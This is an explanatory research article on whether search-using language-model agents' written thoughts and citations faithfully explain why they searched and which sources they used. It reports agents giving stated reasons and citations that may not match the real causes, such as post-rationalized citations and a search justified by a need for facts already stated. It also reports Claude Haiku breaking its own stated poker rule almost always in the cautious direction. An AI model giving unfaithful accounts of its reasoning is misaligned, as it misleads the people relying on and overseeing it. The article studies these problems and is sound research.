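# Can a retrieval agent explain why it searched and what it used?

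## What does a retrieval agent do, and what would it mean to explain it?

A retrieval agent is a language model that answers questions using a search engine. It decides when to search, what to search for, which results to rely on and when it has enough to answer. It also gives an account of what it did by writing some reasoning before each search, sometimes citing sources in its answer, and responding when a user asks afterwards why it searched or where a fact came from. Readers rely on this account when deciding whether to believe the answer. The account may not match what the model did even when the answer is right, and it is usually harder to check than the answer.

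In retrieval-augmented generation, the older way of connecting a language model to a search engine, a program searches once using the user's words and gives the results to the model, which then writes an answer. There is no point in asking this model why it searched, because it had no choice. In a retrieval agent, the model itself decides whether to search.

### From prompted agents to trained ones

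In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave the loop a form that search agents still use. They prompted PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, to alternate between a thought in plain language, an action, and the resulting observation. For factual questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia page by name and receive its first five sentences, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer.

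Formally, ReAct treats thoughts as actions. It lets the agent choose from A ∪ L, where A is the set of things the agent can do to the outside world and L is the set of all possible pieces of language. An action from A returns something from Wikipedia, while an action from L only adds to the context, the text from which the model generates its next word. A thought such as "I need to find the architect" therefore describes the agent's situation and is also an input to its next step, and it can function as an input even if the description is false.

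Yao and colleagues picked six training questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages to answer. They wrote out thoughts and actions for each question by hand and put these worked examples in the prompt. When PaLM then wrote that it needed to search for something, it was continuing the style of narration in those handwritten examples.

Yao and colleagues listed transparency as a benefit of ReAct, since readers could tell the model's own knowledge from outside information and could inspect its thoughts to understand the "decision basis" of its actions. They read 200 trajectories (full records of a run, with its thoughts, queries, retrieved passages and answer in order) by hand, half from ReAct and half from a version that reasoned without searching. When ReAct answered correctly, the reasoning and facts were sound in 94% of cases, compared with 86%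 for the version without search. This is decent evidence that the thoughts were mostly true about the world, but it is not evidence about whether they were the reason the model acted as it did.

The thoughts may not have mattered much. When Yao and colleagues removed them from the prompt and left only actions, accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 27.4% to 25.7%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's gains on AlfWorld, a text game of household tasks, to the similarity between the worked examples and the task at hand, not to the interleaving of reasoning with action. AlfWorld tests planning rather than search, so this result suggests only that the same might be true of retrieval agents.

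In one variant of ReAct, a written rule decides when to search, so the reason for each search is known. The program first samples several answers from the model without searching. If the most common answer appears in fewer than half of the samples, the program passes the question to the version that searches. The search therefore happens because the model's answers from memory disagreed with one another. Later agents have no such rule outside the model.

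Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, dropped the worked examples and trained the behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a numerical reward strengthens whatever preceded success. They started from openly released Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The model writes its thoughts, queries and final answer between separate pairs of markers. When the software detects the end of a query, it halts the model, runs the search, pastes the top three passages into the text and lets the model continue. The run ends when the model writes an answer or has taken four actions. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." A reader of the trajectory could easily mistake that first-person remark for the model's own reasoning.

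The reward is as simple as it could be:

r = EM(predicted answer, reference answer)

EM stands for exact match, which is 1 if the two strings agree and 0 if they do not. This is outcome-only training, in which the thoughts and queries get no reward of their own. The update adjusts how likely the model is to write the words it wrote, excluding the retrieved passages, based only on whether the final answer matched. A thought that misdescribes the agent's situation gets the same credit as a true one if the right answer follows. *ReSearch* (2025) uses the same method, with no examples of reasoning for the agent to imitate.

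Averaged over seven question sets, the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 reached 43.1% exact matches, against 30.4% for the same family of model with a single fixed search. Two details of its training matter more for its explanations. The prompt includes the instruction "if you find you lack some knowledge, you can call a search engine", which supplies the reason the model later gives for searching. The number of searches per question also rose during training, so searching may have become partly a habit. The model could therefore write "I need to find out" before a search whether or not it lacked the information, though neither detail shows that its stated reasons are false.

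Jin and colleagues show a run in which this seems to happen. The agent is asked for the city and state where the singer behind the perfume "Curious" was born. Its first search leads to Britney Spears and its second to her birthplace, McComb, Mississippi. In its next thought, the agent restates that birthplace in full, then writes "I need to find out which city and state that is" and searches a third time. Jin and colleagues interpret this last search as self-verification, and they may be right. But the agent doesn't mention checking in that thought. It writes that it needs information it has just stated. Its stated reason therefore differs from the researchers' explanation, habit would be a third explanation, and we can't tell which is right by rereading the text.

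### An example, and the claims inside it

In a simpler, invented run, the agent is asked what year the architect of the Sydney Opera House won the Pritzker Prize. The correct answer is 2003, when the Danish architect Jørn Utzon won it (Pritzker Architecture Prize, 2003).

The agent writes that it needs to find the architect. It searches for "Sydney Opera House architect" and receives passage 1, a history of the building that names Utzon. It writes that it now needs the year of his prize, searches for "Jørn Utzon Pritzker Prize", and receives passages 2 to 5. Of these, only passages 2 and 4 give the year. The agent answers "2003 [2]". In the notation of *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the run is the sequence {t₁, q₁, D₁, t₂, q₂, D₂, t₃, A}, where each t is a thought, each q a query, each D the set of passages returned, and A the answer.

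Someone who takes this run at face value will come away believing four things.

- The agent lacked the answer. This is a claim about model memory, meaning what the model can answer from its trained weights without searching. It is false if the same model gives 2003 time after time with search switched off.
- The lack led to the search. A model can lack an answer and still search for another reason, for instance because its training has made a search the normal opening move.
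- The query followed from the thought. The words match well enough, but the model might have sent the same query after a different thought, or after none.
- Passage 2 produced the answer. The year could as well have come from passage 4 or from memory, with the "[2]" added because an answer ought to have a citation. Attaching a citation or a reason to something that came from elsewhere is called post-rationalization.

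These can be true or false in nearly any combination, and the difference between the first two is easy to miss. Suppose the model can produce 2003 from memory, but something in its internal state registers doubt, and that doubt triggers the search. Then "I don't know this" is false about the model's memory but close to the truth about why it searched. A model can also lack the answer and search for unrelated reasons.

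The explanation reaches the reader in several forms, which can be evidence of different things. Thoughts come before the action and feed into it, so they can be causes of the action as well as reports on it. A citation comes after the text it supports. Language models write from left to right, so in "2003 [2]" the marker cannot have caused the model to write the year; at best it accurately records what did. An answer to a later question, such as "why did you search for the architect?", comes after the run has finished. The model produces it from the text of the run, which any other reader could also use, and it is not obvious that the model has anything more to go on.

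The surrounding software, not the model, keeps the log, which shows which queries went out, what came back and in what order. The log can refute an explanation, as when an agent cites a passage that no search returned, but it cannot confirm one. In the opera house run, the log proves that passages 2 and 4 were both in the context before the agent wrote "2003", but not whether the agent used either one.

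Most older methods of explaining AI systems score how much each part of one input influenced one output. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should explain an agent's whole trajectory instead. They write this as τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), where s is the agent's state, a its actions and o its observations. They call written reasoning necessary but insufficient, because it is the agent's own report and can differ from the causes of its behaviour, so they want every stated intention compared with the logged action. That would catch an agent that announces one search and performs another, but not one that performs the search it announced for a reason other than the one it gave.

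### Faithful, plausible and correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, provide terms for that last case. An explanation's plausibility is how far it convinces people, and its faithfulness is how accurately it represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. Both are separate from whether the answer is correct. In the opera house run, if the agent took the year from memory, then "2003 [2]" is correct and plausible but unfaithful. If passage 2 had contained a misprint and the agent had copied it, "2013 [2]" would be wrong but faithful. An agent that wrote "I searched because I search before almost every answer" might be giving a faithful explanation that few readers would find satisfying.

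Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A garbled explanation would at least have made the judge suspicious.

From these definitions, Jacovi and Goldberg draw rules that exclude the most natural ways to test faithfulness. Evaluators should not ask people to rate it, because people who need an explanation do not know how the model works, so their ratings measure plausibility. Nor should evaluators compare the explanation with a human-written reference answer, since that measures how the model ought to have reasoned. An explanation's usefulness is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words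 whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided. Citations could work in the same way. If an agent tended to cite tidily when it was right and sloppily when it was wrong, its citations would help readers judge its answers without showing whether it had used any of the cited passages.

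Part of the literature on search agents uses "faithful" more loosely than Jacovi and Goldberg do. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, divide a trajectory into links from thought to search, from retrieved information to the next thought, and from the last thought to the answer. They call a link faithful when the later text fits the earlier text, and they score this partly with a judge model, a language model that marks another model's output against written criteria. The score is informative, because an agent's thoughts can't explain its queries if the two are unrelated. But two pieces of text can fit each other well even when something else produced both, so a good fit falls short of faithfulness by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard.

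Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against expecting an explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it leaves things out, and anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which it is wrong. They propose instead to judge how faithful an explanation is for a given model and kind of question. That seems the only workable standard for a retrieval agent. For example, a model's thoughts might be a fair guide to why it searches when a question is about an obscure topic, but a poor guide when the topic is well known.

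### Changing the alleged cause

Since readers' ratings are no use, most researchers rely on an old idea about causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, takes it from David Hume and from the philosopher David Lewis, who gave it a precise form in 1973. An event E causally depends on C if E happens when C does, and would not have happened if C had not. Every explanation of the form "I did E because of C" therefore implies a prediction about a run that never took place, in which C is absent. With a language model, researchers can carry out that run and check the prediction.

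*Project Ariadne* (2026) does this with thoughts. It takes a finished trajectory and replaces the thought at step k with one that contradicts it, written in the notation of causal inference as do(sₖ = s′ₖ). The "do" means that the experimenter forces the change, rather than the model arriving at it by itself. Everything before step k stays the same. The agent then writes all the later steps again, and the experimenter compares the new answer with the old one. In the opera house run, the first thought might become "The architect was Jørn Utzon, so I do not need to look that up." If the agent still searches for the architect of the Sydney Opera House, the original thought probably didn't cause the search.

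The same design works on passages. To train a better search engine for agents, Liu and colleagues hold the earlier trajectory fixed, insert one of twenty candidate passages at a time, and let the agent continue to a final answer each time. Since nothing else differs at the start, differences between the answers are a fair measure of how each passage affects the run. They wanted to learn which passages are useful, not to test explanations, but a test of citations needs the same experiment.

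A single rerun is weak evidence because language models choose words partly at random and two runs from the same start can differ. The test therefore has to compare how often the agent searches, or answers 2003, over many runs with the alleged cause and many without it. The test applies to the four claims as follows.

| Claim in the opera house run | What the experimenter changes | What would count against the claim |
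|---|---|---|
| The agent lacked the answer | Switches search off and asks repeatedly (a closed-book run) | The agent reliably answers 2003 |
| The lack led to the search | Gives the agent the missing fact before it can search | The agent searches just as often |
| The query followed from the thought | Swaps the thought for a contradictory one | The agent sends the same query |
| Passage 2 produced the answer | Removes passage 2 or changes the year in it | The agent still answers 2003 |

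Only the last three rows are causal tests. The first row just tests what the model can do, so it is the easiest to run and the natural one to start with.

### When two causes are each enough

The test in the bottom row of the table has a flaw, because passages 2 and 4 both give the year. If we remove only one of them, the agent will most likely still answer 2003 from the other, so neither passage would count as having influenced the answer under this test.

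Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Mueller explains it with a standard example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. It would have shattered without Suzy's rock, and likewise without Billy's. By Lewis's condition, the breakage depends on neither rock, which cannot be right, since both hit the bottle. In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's finds no bottle left to hit. Suzy's rock clearly broke the bottle, but the bottle would have broken without it. Preemption also describes an agent that reads the year from passage 2 and would have fallen back on memory only if the passage were missing. An outside observer cannot distinguish this agent from one that used memory and the passage together.

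Such coincidences are rare in ordinary life, but Mueller points out that redundancy is common inside neural networks. For retrieval agents it is close to normal, since a working search engine returns several passages on the same point and the model has often met the fact in training. For Search-R1, Jin and colleagues trained one version of a 14-billion-parameter model to reason without search and another to search. On the trivia test TriviaQA, the version without search got 62.6% of the questions exactly right and the searching version got 67.6%. These add up to more than 100%, so the two versions must have shared correct answers on at least 30% of the questions, and the real overlap is probably much larger. Memory alone could therefore have been enough for a good part of the test, and it would be hard to check a citation on such an answer by removing the cited passage.

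Mueller proposes removing causes in sets as well as singly, and adding causes as well as removing them. In the opera house run, that means removing passages 2 and 4 together, then restoring passage 2 alone. If the closed-book run gives no reliable answer, and the agent fails with both passages removed but succeeds once passage 2 is restored, then passage 2 is sufficient by itself. This is a definite result, though it is less than the citation implies, because passage 4 may be sufficient too. Five passages have only 32 subsets, so researchers can test them all, but fifty documents have far too many, and researchers have to choose which ones to test.

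The role of memory is harder to test, because nobody can remove a single fact from a model's weights as cleanly as a passage from its context. One option is to use questions that the model cannot answer closed-book. Another is to alter the passages so that they contradict memory, for example by changing 2003 to 1998 in both, and check which year the agent gives. If it gives 1998, the passages can override what the model remembers. But the original run had no such conflict, and an agent may follow its documents when they disagree with its memory and still rely on memory when the two agree. The altered run shows what the agent would do with such documents, which is often more useful to know, but we can still only infer what happened in the run that the user saw.

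A thought can cause a query, the query can bring the passages, and the passages can produce the answer, without the thought being a cause of the answer. Mueller shows why with a story about a hiker. A boulder rolls towards her, she ducks because of the boulder, and she survives because she ducked, yet the boulder did not cause her survival. Similarly, suppose an agent first names the wrong architect, searches to check, finds Utzon and answers 2003. Each step depends on the one before, but the answer would have been the same without the original mistake. Each link in a trajectory therefore needs its own test, and combining the results does not automatically explain the whole trajectory.

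### Looking inside the model

All these experiments change text. Researchers who have a model's weights can also inspect and change the computation that turns input text into output text.

Each layer of a language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. Whatever the model uses from the context or from memory has to pass through them. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property off the activations. If h is the list of activations at one position, the probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and predicts a search when w·h + b is above zero and no search otherwise. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) uses a linear probe to predict whether a model will call a tool. On arithmetic problems and on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, the predictions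 reached a correlation of 0.4 or more with what the model did (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) across broad regions of nearly every model tested.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Testing whether the information affects behavior requires an intervention. One such intervention is steering, which adds a chosen direction v to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv for some strength α, to see how the model's behavior changes. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a direction that separates runs in which a model calls a tool from runs in which it does not. Pushing the activations along that direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. This is the kind of evidence one would want for a claim such as "the lack led to the search", provided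 that the direction represents a lack of knowledge and not a general readiness to search.

In ablation, the experimenter removes one part of the input, such as a passage, or one part of the computation, and measures what changes. Inside a network, removal usually means replacing a component's activations with their average over ordinary text, because setting them to zero can put the network in a state it never otherwise enters. A finer version, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. For example, the experimenter runs the agent once with 2003 in its passages and once with 1998, then copies a single component's activations from the second run into the first. If the answer moves towards 1998, that component helps to carry the year from the passages to the answer.

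The difficulties with causes apply here too. Mueller notes that some networks contain backup components that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones, which raises the same problem as Billy's rock. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, accepts that changing a truly causal feature should change behaviour predictably. But it calls steering fragile because the effect varies with the layer, the strength, the prompts and the model, and a push meant for one feature can also activate a correlated feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), another review, also finds it unclear how well steering generalises.

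Probes, steering and internal ablation also require access to the model's weights, so outside researchers can use them only on openly released models, most of which are far smaller than commercial systems. With a commercial agent, outsiders can change the question or the documents and compare the answers, but they can change the documents only if the service lets them edit what the search returns.

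## Do the searches follow from the reasons written before them?

The easiest way to check an agent's explanation is to read the trajectory and ask whether each query fits the thought before it, whether the next thought takes account of the results, and whether the answer agrees with the last thought. This requires no reruns or access to the model's weights. It is also the weakest check, because it only compares parts of the text with each other and doesn't change any of them to see the effect, but some search agents still fail it.

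### Three links and their scores

Zhou and colleagues define a measure for each link. They call all three "faithfulness", in the looser sense of the word.

- Think-Search applies to a thought and the query that follows it. The query passes if it is a direct and necessary consequence of a gap in information that the thought identifies or implies. Two scorers mark each pair. One is an entailment model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The other is a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.
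- Information-Think applies to a set of retrieved passages and the thought that follows them. The thought passes if it is a valid summary, synthesis or deduction from the passages. Only the judge model scores this link.
- Think-Answer applies to the last thought and the answer. The answer passes if it follows from the thought. The entailment model scores this link too, alongside a string match that looks for the answer's wording inside the thought.

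Zhou and colleagues scored the published versions of Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA. DeSA's training separates searching from answering. In each cell below, the first number is for Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and the second is for HotpotQA.

| Agent | Exact match | Think-Search (judge) | Information-Think (judge) | Think-Answer (string match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
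| Search-R1, 7B | 0.480 / 0.433 | 0.935 / 0.817 | 0.685 / 0.564 | 0.808 / 0.774 |
| ReSearch, 7B | 0.396 / 0.406 | 0.869 / 0.808 | 0.707 / 0.586 | 0.877 / 0.912 |
| DeSA, 3B | 0.375 / 0.352 | 0.705 / 0.361 | 0.182 / 0.081 | 0.452 / 0.688 |
| DeSA, 7B | 0.468 / 0.424 | 0.627 / 0.256 | 0.255 / 0.160 | 0.575 / 0.485 |

Search-R1's queries nearly always fit its thoughts. Its thoughts fit the search results much less often, and on HotpotQA the judge found that more than four in ten did not. This second kind of mismatch is worse because answering a HotpotQA question usually requires using a fact from one search to write the next query.

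A low Information-Think score shows that the thoughts leave out how the agent used the passages, which is the step a reader would most want to see. It doesn't show that the agent ignored them. The passages remain in the context whether or not the agent writes about them, so the model can copy a name from passage 2 into its next query without mentioning passage 2.

The larger DeSA model has a Think-Search score of 0.256 on HotpotQA in Zhou and colleagues' table, which contradicts their statement that all the agents they tested have high scores. The model still answers almost as accurately as Search-R1, so an agent can evidently find the right answers with thoughts that have little to do with its queries. Zhou and colleagues also read some of Search-R1's trajectories by hand. Its Think-Search failures were mostly thoughts that didn't discuss the next query, rather than thoughts that gave a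 false reason for it. If DeSA fails in the same way, its explanations are missing more often than they are wrong, which is a milder fault.

The researchers then used two of the measures as training rewards and found that a separate reward for correct formatting lowered most of the scores.

### How far to trust the scorers

On Natural Questions, the judge and the entailment model gave the same verdict on 94.7% of Search-R1's Think-Search pairs. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because each of them passed about 94% of the pairs, and two scorers passing that many at random would agree 89% of the time. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Zhou and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.058 and attribute it to the lopsided scores. But the pass rates and agreement rate in the same table imply a kappa of about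 0.5, so the published figure is hard to interpret.

The two scorers disagree about the smaller DeSA model. On HotpotQA, the judge passed 36% of its queries and the entailment model passed 64%. They agreed on 49% of cases, about the rate expected by chance, so we can learn very little from that Think-Search score. The larger DeSA model's low score is more reliable, because the entailment model scored it even lower than the judge did (0.162) and the two agreed on about 80% of cases.

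Think-Answer scores depend heavily on the scorer. Search-R1 gets 0.774 on HotpotQA by string match but 0.461 from the entailment model. When Zhou and colleagues read the disputed cases, they found that the entailment model often rejected short answers that fitted the thought, so they preferred string match. But string match fails answers that paraphrase the thought, and it would pass an answer that appears in the thought only as a rejected option.

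For Information-Think, one of the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand, and the judge agreed with 87 of those labels. This is reasonable agreement, but the judge's instructions are looser than the definition. The judge only has to check whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, so reasoning that misinterprets a passage could still pass.

In one of Search-R1's runs, the agent has to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. It searches for "Louisa Goldman's husband's title" and receives a biography of the banker Walter Sachs, which says he was born "to Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman". The agent then writes that there is no information about her husband and proposes "a different approach", but sends the same query again. Its final answer is "partner", which was her son's position at Goldman Sachs.

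Zhou and colleagues present this run as a failure of Information-Think and a success of Think-Search. Under a literal reading of the judge's instructions, the thought might have passed on Information-Think, since it does discuss the passages. It is also odd to count the second query as following from the thought. The query is on the right topic, but the agent's one definite commitment in the thought was to try something different, and it didn't. A scorer that looks mainly for a shared topic will miss this kind of mismatch, but a program could catch it by comparing the two queries.

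### Do the reasons rest on the evidence?

A thought can fit the next query and still be wrong about the state of the search. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a benchmark that checks thoughts against the evidence the agent had at the time. Three experts labelled 190 trajectories containing over 1,800 steps and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.81). GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 28,493 trajectories as a judge, after its labels were found to match the experts' fairly well (0.73). These trajectories came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with and without worked examples in its prompt, and from four agents trained by reinforcement learning: Search-R1, ReSearch, ASearcher and DeepResearcher.

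SeekBench sorts most thoughts into three types. In information synthesis the agent sums up what it has found, in state assessment it identifies what is missing, and in plan formation it decides what to do next. An agent's reasons for searching mostly belong to the last two. SeekBench counts a thought as grounded only if the retrieved passages explicitly support every factual claim in it.

All the agents do badly by this standard. The untrained model with worked examples has the best overall score, 0.27. Search-R1 scores 0.63 on information synthesis but only 0.08 overall, and no agent reaches 0.2 on plan formation. Shao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improved the answers without teaching the agents to reason from evidence.

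The scoring rule accounts for some of this. It marks any thought that makes no factual claim as ungrounded, such as "I need to find the architect." It also marks a true remark like "none of these passages gives the year" as ungrounded, because no passage can contain a sentence that supports it. So the rule works worst on the thoughts that explain why an agent searched. This also helps explain how Search-R1 can score 0.935 on Think-Search and 0.08 here, since a bare "I need to find X" followed by a search for X passes Think-Search but fails this test.

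Shao and colleagues also describe a run by ReSearch on the question "Who won the first celebrity big brother on channel 5?" The agent retrieves a passage in which the comedian Jack Dee wins Celebrity Big Brother 1. It then writes that it needs to clarify which series is meant and find the winner, and searches again before answering "Jack Dee". Shao and colleagues treat the extra searches as unnecessary and the reasoning as ungrounded. But the question specifies Channel 5, and the line they quote from the passage doesn't mention a channel, so checking which series the question was about may have been sensible. The agent's claim that it still had to find a winner is harder to defend, because the passage had already named one.

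SeekBench has two further tests, which measure what the agents did rather than what they wrote. The first measures whether an agent recovers after finding poor evidence. Agents that refined their query or asked a follow-up question recovered fastest, while repeating a query hardly helped. ASearcher recovered best and also had the most accurate answers, but these two findings are not independent, because the definition of recovery includes giving a correct answer.

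The second test is whether agents stop when the evidence is good enough. The untrained model answered without finding good evidence in 63% of runs, compared with 35% for the trained agents and 23% for Search-R1. Reinforcement learning made this less common, which suggests that the trained agents' decisions to keep searching respond to what they have found. The trained agents were also right more often when they had found good evidence (31.6%) than when they had not (8.4%).

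Search-R1 seems to err in the other direction. It answered only 8.5% of the times its latest results were good, and in 19% of runs it found good evidence but never answered. The 8.5% is easy to misread because the judge rates results against the query, not the user's whole question. In the opera house run, the first search returns clear and sufficient evidence about the architect, but the agent is right to keep searching because it doesn't yet have the year. The 19% is more worrying. If an agent already has what it needs but keeps writing that it needs more information until it runs out of turns, something other than a lack of information is probably causing it to continue.

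### From reasons to decisions, and from decisions to actions

Think-Search treats the link between the agent's reasons and its search as one step, but it may be two. Suppose the agent writes "The passages name the architect but not the year, so I need to find the year", and then sends a query about the year. It has moved from its reasons to a decision, then from the decision to an action, and it could go wrong at either step.

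*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured the two steps separately in simulated Texas Hold'em poker. Poker allows a numerical check on each decision, though it isn't a search task. The study tested two small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

The models nearly always did what they had decided to do. When they had to write their decision on a labelled line before acting, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek and 1.8% for Gemini. When a program had to extract the decision from free text instead, the apparent contradiction rate was 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini, but most of that was the program's error. A player who writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two actions, and the program often picked the wrong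 one. An earlier study, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), used a judge model to rate how well actions matched reasoning, and reported a "knowing-doing gap" in poker. Wang's results suggest that this gap lies mostly between the model's reasons and its decision.

To test that earlier step, Wang had the models write down their equity (roughly, the chance of winning the hand), the pot odds (the share of the final pot that a call would cost), a rule, and a decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, then copied out the rule, which required a raise. It decided to call instead, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength".

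Haiku broke its stated rule in this way in about 11% of decisions, and DeepSeek in about 3%. Of Haiku's 218 violations, 217 were on the cautious side, whereas random arithmetic errors would go in both directions. In an experiment where Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, the violation rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. So some preference for caution was influencing the decisions, and the stated rule was at best part of the reason for them.

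This may not carry over to search. Haiku was departing from a rule it had copied from Wang's prompt, which may differ from departing from a reason it came up with itself. The near-perfect match between decision and action is also less surprising when the model only has to write "call" twice in a row. But search agents repeat themselves too. An agent that writes "I need to find the architect of the Sydney Opera House" and then searches for "Sydney Opera House architect" has written the same thing twice. Search-R1's 0.935 may mostly measure this easy step. SeekBench finds the most problems in the harder step, from the state of the evidence to the decision to search.

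### When the thought improves the search

The best evidence that agents' searches follow from their written thoughts comes from *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to build a better search engine. It gave the search engine the agent's latest thought along with its query. It tested this on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions that often take more than twenty searches, with three open models: Tongyi-DeepResearch, gpt-oss-120B and GLM-4.7. The last two are far larger than the agents in the VERITAS and SeekBench studies.

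In one run, the agent sends the query "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". Given only this query, an ordinary search engine returns results about video game studios. In the thought before the query, the agent writes that it is looking for a composer who recorded a piece in a backroom studio, that earlier searches identified the composer's award as a Grammy, and that the genre with a "euphoric finale" is probably progressive house. Including this thought gives the search engine much more information about what the agent is looking for.

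Chen and colleagues trained one search engine on queries alone and another on thoughts and queries together, to separate the effect of the thoughts from the effect of training. Including the thoughts raised the agents' accuracy by about 7 to 8 percentage points, for example from 59.4% to 66.3% for Tongyi-DeepResearch, and reduced the number of searches they needed. With an off-the-shelf search engine, the thoughts added 7 points for Tongyi-DeepResearch, 4 for gpt-oss-120B and almost nothing for GLM-4.7.

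Some of this gain comes from telling the search engine more about the task. When Chen and colleagues supplied the user's original question in place of the thought, they got between a third and just over half of the improvement. The rest must come from something the question doesn't contain, such as what the agent has learned or suspects. Supplying all the earlier thoughts along with the latest one made the results worse. Chen and colleagues think this is because the latest thought already repeats many of the confirmed findings and leaves out guesses that the agent has abandoned.

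So these thoughts contain real information about what the agent is looking for, and a reader can use it much as the search engine does. But the experiment doesn't show that the thoughts produced the queries. The thought helped because it contained details the query left out, like the Grammy and progressive house. If anything, this shows how much of a thought can fail to reach the query. As Jacovi and Goldberg warn, an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

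### A fit with another cause

The model writes its thought and its query from the same context, which includes the user's question and all the results so far. If the user asks about the architect of the Sydney Opera House, a thought about finding the architect and a query about the architect are both likely because of the question, whether or not the thought leads to the query. The match could also come from a habit learned in training, or from a decision to search that researchers can read in the model's activations before the thought begins.

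A simple experiment would show how much of the fit between thoughts and searches comes from the shared question. It would pair the first thought from one run with the first query from another run on the same question. A thought can't have caused a query in a different run, yet "I need to find out who designed the Sydney Opera House" fits "Sydney Opera House architect", and both the judge and the entailment model would presumably pass it. If mismatched pairs scored almost as high as genuine ones, a Think-Search score of 0.935 would be no evidence that the thoughts direct the searches.

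A search can match the reason written before it even when that reason is false. In the "Curious" run, Search-R1's last query matched its thought, but the query was for a birthplace that the model had just given.

Coherence is still worth measuring, because a thought can hardly be the reason for a query that has nothing to do with it. Apart from scorer errors, the share of searches that the thoughts faithfully explain can't be larger than the share in which thought and query fit. For the larger DeSA model on HotpotQA, the thoughts can therefore explain at most about a quarter of the searches, which is enough to conclude that they are a poor guide to them. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the limit is 93.5%, and the true figure could be anywhere below it.

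## Does the agent search because it lacks the answer?

In the "Curious" run, the trajectory alone refuted Search-R1's stated reason for its third search. An agent's first search is harder to judge, because the trajectory doesn't show what the model could have answered from memory. We need closed-book runs to check a claim like "I need to find out".

### When does a model need a search?

Researchers used to have people, or a strong language model, decide which questions require a tool, and then applied the same labels to every model they tested. Cheng, Fan and colleagues, in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, object that one model may reliably answer a question that another can't. They define search necessity separately for each model. They ask model f the question x ten times without tools, with enough randomness in its choice of words for the answers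 to vary, and set

n_f(x) = 0 if all ten answers are correct, and 1 if any answer is wrong.

A score of 1 means the model needs the tool. A model that gives 2003 in all ten closed-book runs of the Sydney Opera House question doesn't need to search, but one that gives 2003 nine times and 2001 once does.

This is a strict standard. A model that is right 95% of the time will still fail at least one of ten runs on about 40% of such questions, so "needed" covers everything from questions the model never gets right to ones it occasionally misses. "Not needed" is much more reliable, since a model that is right half the time has only about a one in a thousand chance of passing. That reliability matters more for our purpose, because we use "not needed" as evidence against "I need to find out".

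The definition applies to whole questions, but an agent gives reasons for single searches. A model might know that Utzon designed the opera house but not know when he won the prize. It would need to search to answer the whole question, but if it gave "I need to find the architect" as its reason, that would be false. To check the reason for a single search, an experimenter should ask the model that search's question closed-book.

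### How often do models search without needing to?

Cheng and colleagues gave four small open models a search tool for 817 TruthfulQA questions and a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems. They counted a mismatch whenever a model used a tool it didn't need or failed to use one it needed. The mismatch rate ranged from 30.8% to 41.8% on TruthfulQA and from 26.5% to 54.0% on arithmetic.

On 38% of the arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B used the calculator although it could solve the problem every time without it. Llama-3.2-3B made the opposite error on 39% of the problems, not using the calculator when it needed it.

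For TruthfulQA, the published counts also show how many of the searches were unnecessary. The percentages below are arithmetic on those counts.

| Model | Searches | Share made on questions it always answered correctly | Search rate when needed | Search rate when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 177 | 61.0% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 292 | 64.7% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 220 | 55.5% | 43% | 21% |
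| Llama-3.2-3B | 162 | 64.2% | 26% | 17% |

The models made 55% to 65% of their searches on questions they had answered correctly in all ten closed-book runs. Cheng and colleagues didn't collect stated reasons, but if the models had written "I don't know this" before every search, they would have been wrong more than half the time.

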